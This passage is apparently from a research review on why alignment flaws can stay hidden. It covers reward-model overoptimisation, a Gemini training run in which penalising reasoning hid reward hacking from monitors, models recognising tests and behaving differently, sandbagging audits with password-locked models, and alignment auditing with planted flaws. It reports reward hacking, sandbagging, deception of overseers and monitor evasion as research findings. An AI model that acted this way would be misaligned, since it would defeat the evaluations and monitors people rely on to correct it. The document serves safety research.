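The owner could have asked an AI which questions to ask, but might not have been able to judge the answer. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another thinks the procedure is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, however long they argue. He could make a small batch and set fire to a pinch of it, which is probably safer than Wentworth suggests, but some dangerous technologies have no small, safe version to try.

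Other harms are too slow for testing to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a test of its effects on the population would have needed to be large and run for decades. Public-health scientists did warn about the lead in the 1920s, soon after the fuel went on sale. Part of the failure was therefore that people ignored a warning, and better measurement alone would not have fixed that.

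Hiring experts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people who know little about a field are bad at choosing experts in it. Wentworth's example is software, where outsiders often can't tell a good engineer from a bad one. METR's study of coding patches supports this. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, and an outsider who checked only the test results would have missed their flaws.

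### Capability and human values

All of these problems affect claims about both capability and human values, but mistakes about capability are more likely to be discovered. The table gives an example of each.

| Why people miss the flaw | Claim about capability | Claim about human values |
|---|---|---|
| Training hides it | A program stops reporting errors, but users eventually notice wrong results | An assistant flatters its users, and they are pleased with it |
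| Nobody knows what to look for | Someone tries a new task and the system fails | Nobody thinks to ask what the system would do with more power |
| The harm is slow | Badly written code becomes hard to maintain within months | People lose the habit of making their own decisions over many years |
| Experts are hard to choose | Their products and predictions leave a record | They disagree about what a good outcome would be |

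Wentworth adds that almost any feedback signal on a difficult task selects for capability, so a poor final check is less of an obstacle to making systems more capable.

With human values, people also have to work out what they want. Wentworth points out that what people say they want often differs from what they approve of in hindsight, how satisfied they report being at the time, and what they choose. All of these change over time. A developer who trains a system on one of them has already chosen which one matters, and trial and error can't show whether that choice was right.

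People would reliably object to being killed, which is a good reason to think that the final check can rule out disasters they recognise. But they can only object if they understand what a plan would lead to. The owner of the fusion generator would have objected to a bomb too, had they recognised the risk of one. This argument is also little help in Christiano's scenario, in which most people say they are satisfied.

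The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt that developers will keep finding usable measures of capability, but much more reason to doubt that they will notice when a system's values are subtly wrong.

### Turner's reply about feedback

Step 1 seems to assume that a feedback signal is no good unless it would be safe to maximise. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects this assumption. Feedback changes how a network works inside, whether or not the network is optimising for that feedback.

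Turner gives the example of a model that says it hates dogs and then denies having said so. If a developer catches the lie and penalises it, training weakens whatever produced it. The model may become more honest in similar situations, even though the penalty is an imperfect measure of honesty. Turner is mainly concerned with which ways of thinking each training signal strengthens.

Another participant objected that if training works, it should find systems that pursue positive feedback, because pursuing feedback is an effective way to get it. Turner replied that this doesn't follow, because human brains seem to learn from something like reward and people value it to some extent, but most don't spend their lives maximising it.

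Turner is right that a flawed signal can produce a good system, but the signal may not show whether it has. Suppose a developer can catch lies only about facts it can check. A model that is always honest and a model that lies only about things the developer can't check will both receive no penalties. Training could produce either one, depending on what it happens to strengthen, and the developer needs some further check to find out which it has.

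Wentworth replied that his argument was about that further check, meaning whatever a person ultimately looks at to decide how well the system is doing, rather than the reward used in training. If developers use reward only to shape a model, the argument applies to the observations they use to decide how to set the reward.

The two then talked in person, and Turner came to agree with much of this. He accepted that developers can't solve alignment just by watching whether a model behaves well, without understanding its internals. He also accepted that they can't train one model after another and adjust the method according to how aligned each one seems, unless they have substantial theory to help interpret the results. Turner still thought Wentworth's original comment expressed this poorly, and he saw no reason why human approval must fail badly as a training signal.

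Their shared position is weaker than step 6, because it allows that feedback and good theory together could be enough. An engineer who understands metal fatigue can reject an aircraft part that has never failed, because the theory predicts that it will crack. Alignment researchers don't have a theory of neural networks that is nearly as reliable.

### Using AI to improve the check

Developers could also use AI to improve human feedback. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate a more capable system, and then repeat the process with each new generation. The assistants' help should improve as systems get better at fooling people.

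Wentworth has two objections. First, to train an assistant to help with feedback, people must be able to tell what counts as help, so their judgement is still the final check. Second, for the approach to work, exposing a deception would have to be easier than carrying it out in nearly every case, because a hostile system would seek out the exceptions. He thinks existing contests between deceivers and people trying to expose them show that there are many.

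Suppose that reviewers with AI assistants can expose 99% of possible deceptions. They would catch 99% of deceptions chosen at random, but none from a system that had learned to use only the other 1%. A system that hadn't learned this would have to experiment, and reviewers would catch it 99 times, on average, before its first success. This should give developers plenty of warning. But if developers only penalised each deception and kept training, they would be teaching the system which deceptions reviewers miss.

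In a 2022 discussion, Christiano defended a similar design in which one part of a model, the planner, proposes plans and another part, the supervisor, helps people evaluate them. Both learn from the same data, so anyone who expects the planner to outgrow the supervisor has to explain why whatever improved the planner didn't also improve the supervisor. This is a good answer to the worry that the supervisor will fall behind. But people still judge the supervisor's answers during training, so it could learn their blind spots. Christiano himself says the design could fail if the evaluations aren't good enough, or if the planner earns high scores only so that it can pursue other aims later.

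A separate proposal addresses systems that make people easier to satisfy by changing what they want. Developers would model how a system influences people, then optimise for the feedback those people would have given without that influence. Wentworth considers this a step in the right direction, although the hypothetical feedback would still be a proxy.

In one experiment, people who lacked expert knowledge did better with an AI assistant than either they or the assistant did alone, which is some evidence that AI assistance works. Sceptics reply that the people and the model were good at different things, an advantage that would disappear once AI systems were better at everything. More encouragingly, the people could use knowledge they didn't have themselves. But if experts had labelled the assistant's training data, that knowledge had already passed a human check, and nobody could provide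 such labels for a system that knows more than any expert.

### Learning from failures

Wentworth's essay mostly treats the design loop as either working or failing. One commenter objected that fields differ in how soon feedback arrives, how good it is and how many attempts people get. Researchers can also restate a problem to make it easier to work on. For example, some who study how to get a model to report what it knows propose solutions to a simplified version of the problem and look for counterexamples. Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible is one of the main ways forward. He thinks this is the central reason interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is so valuable.

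In the example with 100 flaws, 20 are hidden at first. If a quarter of the remaining hidden flaws come to light in each round, perhaps because people use the system in new ways, only about one is still hidden after ten rounds. If none ever comes to light, all 20 remain. Many coding faults probably do come to light over time, because somebody eventually runs the code. Nobody knows how quickly flaws in a system's values come to light.

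In the 2022 discussion, Christiano argued that developers can almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in ways its designers did not intend, before it becomes dangerous. If deceptive systems turn out to be a problem, he gave better than even odds that researchers can study those early too. He added that many safety methods depend on something developers can test. For example, if a method requires them to understand a model's internal workings, they can check whether they understand those of today's models.

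The other participant doubted that laboratory results would carry over to systems that act in the real world. For example, a system might store information in notes on the internet, which tools for inspecting its neural network don't cover. Christiano replied that if such changes happen often, researchers could study them in advance, so anyone who expects a single sudden change has to explain why it would coincide with the danger.

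In 2025 another researcher argued that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes, as engineers do when a bridge falls. For example, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", developers learned something about what not to do. This works only if no single failure is fatal, and the researcher thinks none will be, because new models require a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat better than the ones before. Each aligned model can help to supervise its successor, which will be the weaker of the two for most of its training.

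A researcher at Anthropic replied that a misaligned model could do lasting harm without being able to take over the world. Developers will very likely use it to help design its successor, and it could make that successor pursue the misaligned model's aims instead of the developers'. This failure might have no visible signs, unlike a bridge collapse. The two agree that current models are quite well aligned. The Anthropic researcher adds that people can still find problems by reading what models do, but expects this to get much harder as models become more capable than people.

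They also disagreed about whether the gap between one model and the next is growing. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index suggest different answers, and neither measures how hard the next model is to supervise, which the argument depends on.

The Anthropic researcher thinks developers could end up with a reliable way to identify misaligned models but no good way to repair them. They could train a model until the detector stopped flagging it, but the model might only have learned to evade the detector. In that case, they would also lose the detector as an audit measure.

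Christiano points out that if people fix small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take expensive precautions.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could iterate more cautiously, starting with a somewhat powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and working towards one that accepts it in all situations. It doesn't recommend this as a route to superintelligence, calling it reckless and likely to fail.

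Almost by definition, developers must get alignment right the first time a failure would be irreversible. This is easy to confuse with the much less plausible claim that they can't learn anything useful before then. They can learn from earlier failures about any flaw that also appears in weaker systems, but those failures are less help with flaws that appear only once a system is more capable than the people checking it.

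### The dispute over alignment audits

If the final check is a proxy, researchers can at least try to measure how good it is. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Marks, who works at Anthropic, wants researchers to build tools that help AI agents audit models for worrying goals or behaviour, and to judge the tools by how much they raise the agents' success rate.

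The test requires models with known flaws. Researchers train a flaw into a model, or instruct the model to behave as if it had one, then have an AI agent try to find it. They run the agent many times with different tools and compare the results. In Anthropic's first tests, the most useful tools seemed to be those that examine a model's internal workings and those that search its training data by meaning.

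Marks thinks alignment research suffers because it has no agreed score. New researchers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and the field relies on a few leading figures who disagree with one another. Researchers who design training algorithms or make models run faster don't have this problem, because they agree on which numbers should go up. Their numbers aren't perfect either, but in practice few people waste time gaming them.

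In a reply to Marks, the researcher Richard Ngo objects that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, and that nobody can compare these with the old ones on a single scale. If physicists had settled on a number to improve after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. Ngo wants junior researchers to develop their own judgement, and believes that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people.

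Marks accepts that a bad metric is worse than none, but argues that this one could be good and that Ngo hasn't shown what is wrong with it. Marks also thinks solving a problem nobody else can is a great way to show that an insight is real. The atomic bomb, for example, was convincing evidence that physicists understood the atom.

Whether a bad measure is worse than none depends on what people would use instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten research groups each choose between two approaches, only one of which works. If each group relies on its own judgement and is right 60% of the time, about six groups choose correctly, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10,000. If they all follow a shared metric that is right 70% of the time, the average rises to seven, but there is a 30% chance that all ten are wrong. The field could get some of the improvement in the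 average, and keep some of the protection against total failure, by using the metric while continuing to fund groups that ignore it.

This example exaggerates the difference, because real groups read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. Marks's complaint about deference to a few leaders suggests that the groups' judgements are already far from independent.

Other researchers liked the proposal more but worried about the test models. Fabien Roger thinks building good ones is the hardest and most valuable part. He expects most tools to find a given flaw almost always or almost never. He therefore considers a tool that catches flaws other methods miss entirely much more valuable than one that raises success from 50% to 60%. He also expects results to vary greatly from one test model to another, whereas a model that improves on one capability benchmark usually improves on others.

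Ryan Greenblatt is mainly concerned that the test models may be too unlike the systems he worries about most. Current models are bad at hiding information, so researchers can often expose a planted goal just by testing how the model behaves. He doesn't expect such tests to work on the most dangerous systems.

Good test models also take a long time to build. Marks had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, which had taken one person 8 to 12 months, though another of similar quality might now take 1.5 to 3. The researchers therefore had to use the same model to improve their auditing agent and to test it. This is risky because an audit becomes easy once someone knows roughly what to look for, and researchers who know the answer can reveal it in their instructions to the agent.

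Planting flaws lets researchers estimate how many flaws a review misses, which they can't do with an ordinary review. In the example with 100 flaws, the reviewers couldn't know that 20 were hidden. Suppose researchers had planted 50 more, and the reviewers had found 40 of those along with 80 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers catch 80% of flaws, so there were about 100 natural ones. But if they catch only half of the natural flaws, there were 160, and 80 are still hidden. Researchers can't tell from the planted flaws which of these is true.

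Marks recognises this danger and wants to test auditors on natural flaws as well. One way is to give them a model that has already been in public use and see whether they find the problems its users found. Examples of such problems are Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking and the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. This test would show whether planted flaws are easier to find than the kind of natural flaws users notice, but it can't measure how many flaws the auditors and the users both miss.

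## How training and test recognition can hide performance

Wentworth argues that training can remove the signs of a problem without removing the problem. Because the usual signs disappear, researchers need a second source of information to show that this has happened. In the best-known experiment, they built that source themselves.

### Over-optimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the quality of a chatbot's answers changes as optimisation raises their score from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels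 to serve as proxies.

They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning updates the language model itself to raise the proxy scores of its answers. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, which is the result Neth cites.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score R for each method. Let d be the distance between the model's original answers and the optimised ones (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Then

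best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how much quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 at a distance of 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 answers raises the distance to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

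Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so they degraded less under optimisation, and training them on more data also helped. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

The paper also estimates what developers gain by training a new reward model on fresh feedback at regular intervals. If they cover the same total distance in k rounds, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score rises by

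β × d × log k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. This supports the optimists, because replacing a proxy that has stopped working does help, although with diminishing returns. But the calculation assumes that every new proxy learns from correct labels, and the experiment leaves out the mistakes human raters make. A developer with only the proxy would also see its score rise throughout and have no obvious reason to stop.

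The experiment used language models from the GPT-3 series, which Gao and colleagues thought were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits those too. Such training often exploits the length of answers, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts to measure true quality, and those verdicts are also a proxy.

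### The Gemini reasoning penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a more recent case that Google found in one of its own training runs. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the reasoning could have concluded that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

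Those two figures alone can't show whether the model took more shortcuts or fewer. Suppose it took 100 at the start, 89 openly and 11 silently. If the open ones fell by 61%, to about 35, and made up 63.6% of the new total, that total would be about 55. The penalty would then have nearly halved the number of shortcuts while making the remaining ones harder to spot.

A third figure makes this reading unlikely. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's safety report, which says that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during training. The passage also makes clear that the 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, not the number of shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, about 80 would have been open and 46 silent. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about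 10%, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence for both the size of the effect and its cause comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

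Reading a model's reasoning is most useful when the model can't easily control what it writes there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring such control did not exist yet.

### How often models recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and can measure it by asking a model whether a conversation is a test, or by counting how often the model raises the possibility unprompted.

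*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Anthropic's oldest entry, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, so size may explain part of Anthropic's improvement.

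These scores don't mean that models know for sure when they are being tested. In a separate comparison, six models judged transcripts of real coding work, and about half of their answers called it a test. The scores also depend heavily on the method. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best questions for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

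Asking a model whether it is being tested also hints that it might be, so the UK's AI Security Institute counted unprompted mentions too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. But when asked, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling these tests from real use, so its lower rate of mentions doesn't show that it was worse at recognising them.

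The gap between the two measures was much larger for the next release. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the Institute's results for that release from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing.

| Model | Identified tests when asked afterwards | Mentioned being tested unprompted |
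|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have thought that awareness had fallen by about four fifths, when the ability to recognise tests had more than tripled. Google's run followed a similar pattern, although the figures for Opus don't show why the mentions became rarer. They also can't show how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test at the time without mentioning it, because a model may recognise a test only when asked.

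Mentions of being tested can also become more frequent during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, which reports a rise from 20% to 80%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. That evaluator at least knew there was a problem. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model might rarely recognise tests or might rarely mention that it does.

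### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test, and even say so, without acting any differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish this recognition from a change in behaviour. The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

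*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. Almost every model showed much less bias when a sentence was added to the prompt to identify it as part of an evaluation. A test that models recognise could therefore make them look much less biased than they are in ordinary use.

*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) studied three kinds of misbehaviour: distorting information, carrying out risky actions and selectively underperforming. Telling models about the evaluation shifted their behaviour in all three towards what looks safer. For underperformance, this was a small shift towards doing worse, which would make a model look safer than it is on a test of a dangerous capability.

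Both experiments used an explicit notice, which is a much stronger cue than anything a model would normally find in a test. Evidence on awareness that arises without such a notice is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues describe peer-reviewed work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's internal signal of being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. When Knecht and colleagues added statements of awareness to the reasoning of open-weight models or removed them, the models' answers changed little or not at all. A comment on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that awareness made Gemini models act more safely in some cases and less safely in others, such as when a model decided that the test measured its skill at deception and that it ought to pass.

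If recognition does affect behaviour, a change in how often models recognise tests can look like a change in how they behave. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of cases they take to be real and 2% of cases they take to be tests. If the first recognises 12.5% of tests and the second recognises 45.5%, they will misbehave in 9% and about 6.4% of tests respectively. The second model appears nearly a third safer, but the two would behave identically in real use if they never mistook it for a test. Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because they don't know either rate of misbehaviour, and the mixed results suggest that these rates differ from model to model.

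### Sandbagging and elicitation by training

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its capability on a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm what those models could do. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that might make them look suspicious.

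A second team had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, slightly fewer than it would have by guessing, on average.

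Training worked far better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of how to answer a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been holding back.

The reason for a low score matters less for measuring capability than for catching a deceptive model. If a model scores 40% on a test of a dangerous skill and 70% after training on one example, most of the improvement probably comes from ability the model already had, because one example is too little to teach a difficult skill from nothing. The developer should therefore plan for a model that can score 70%, whatever the reason for the first result.

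The method needs correct demonstrations, which are hard to supply once a model can solve problems that its testers can't. The demonstrations also have to come from tasks where the model is sandbagging, because training on other tasks didn't restore performance. Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that Taylor and colleagues had made to underperform. They caution that a model with its own reasons for holding back might be harder to bring to full performance. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training would expose sandbagging in today's strongest models.

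This kind of elicitation doesn't help much to measure alignment. Training a model on an honest answer could make it more honest on that test, so the developer would no longer be measuring how honest it was before the training.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently in tests they recognise, evaluators can try to make the tests look like real use. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same kinds of tools and messages. They then simulated ordinary tasks in it, taken from their own staff's use of the product, and asked several models to tell the simulations from the originals. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

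The new environment also improved on the testing tool it was based on. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the original tool to be more test-like 74% of the time. But models could still distinguish the simulation from real use when the task gave them an opportunity for sabotage, because a realistic environment can't hide that a task is unusual.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. If the same task came up in real work, the model would presumably be just as suspicious, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This is a good argument for tasks that do come up, but nobody has yet used a model in many of the situations evaluators worry about, so there is no real behaviour to compare with the test.

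The sabotage tests covered four models and found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but all the ones that people reviewed were false alarms. Souly and colleagues describe this as initial evidence, because a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would notice. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that realistic environments reduce test recognition than that they reveal how a model would behave under temptation.

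Evaluators can also take real conversations and have the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine closing messages this way. The model that wrote the original conversation still affected whether judges thought the conversation was a test, so reused conversations are an imperfect substitute for the tested model's own work.

### Measuring internal activity

A model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its output might still show this in its internal activity, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. Heidari and colleagues looked for such a signal in six open-weight models. They measured how the activity differed between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an evaluator, then used that difference to sort new prompts. At the best layer of each network, this method separated test questions from real conversations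 with a score above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

The signal was almost no help in predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. In every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs contained no such mention, and the correlation between the signal and the mentions never exceeded 0.19. Most of the correlations were no stronger than those from a random direction in the network. One explanation is that models recognise many tests without saying so. Another is that the signal partly reflects how benchmark questions are written, which a network could detect without recognising the questions as a test.

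To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, and to avoid discussing evaluation in its reasoning. They used the sign to check the accuracy of ten simple detectors, 22 measures from a method that translates the model's internal activity into words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about that activity. None of these reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

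The sign is an imperfect answer key. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was being evaluated, it added the sign to 94.3% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but to only 6.3% on a test of harmful actions by agents and 0.4% on another agent test. Unless the model disbelieved what it was told, it probably often recognizes agent tests without adding the sign. The detectors were also at a disadvantage because the researchers built them on the model as it was before the extra training. In other respects the test was easy, since the model relied on obvious cues such as the format of exam questions.

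In the auditing game, a similar detector correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also flagged some harmless models. These methods depend on researchers having found the right signal and on that signal meaning the same thing across models. They can show that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use on average, but they aren't yet reliable enough to determine whether it recognized the test when it gave a particular answer.

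### Training on an alignment measure or holding it back

Developers can also protect a measure by keeping it out of training, as Google does with written reasoning. But they then give up whatever good the training might have done. For example, penalising the dishonesty a measure detects might make the model more honest.

Bayes' rule shows what the choice depends on. For a model that passes a test of alignment,

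odds that it is aligned = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

Training on the test can improve the odds before the test, but it also makes misaligned models more likely to pass.

Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer keeps the test out of training and discards every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 90% chance of being aligned, and getting one takes two runs on average. If the developer instead trains on the test until every model passes, a pass no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones. Training on the test is therefore the better choice only if it raises the share of aligned models above 90%.

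If only 10% of runs produce an aligned model, a model that passes the same test held in reserve has only a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs five or six runs on average to get a passing model. Training on the test is then better if it raises the share of runs that produce an aligned model from 10% to above 50%. A developer who can do only one run has even more reason to train on the test, because rejecting the model would leave nothing to release.

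Real training runs are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because a developer would probably use nearly the same method each time. Repeated failures therefore suggest that the method is bad and that the developer should change it instead of trying again until a model passes.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. A developer who trains on a measure can't then use it to find out whether the training improved the model, so they need another measure. Google had the features of the model's solutions, which suggested that shortcuts had become more common. So in that run, the penalty made the reasoning less informative without the improvement in behaviour that might have justified it.

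Developers may be able to get some of both benefits by training on a measure early, while a model is too weak to fake a pass, and keeping other measures to test the finished model. This works only if good behaviour learned early survives later training.

A measure that is held back can also stop working, because a model can learn to recognise a test from other data. Heidari and colleagues found that two open models could partly distinguish tests from ordinary conversations before being trained to act as assistants. The distinction became clearer when developers trained them on example answers, and changed little after that.
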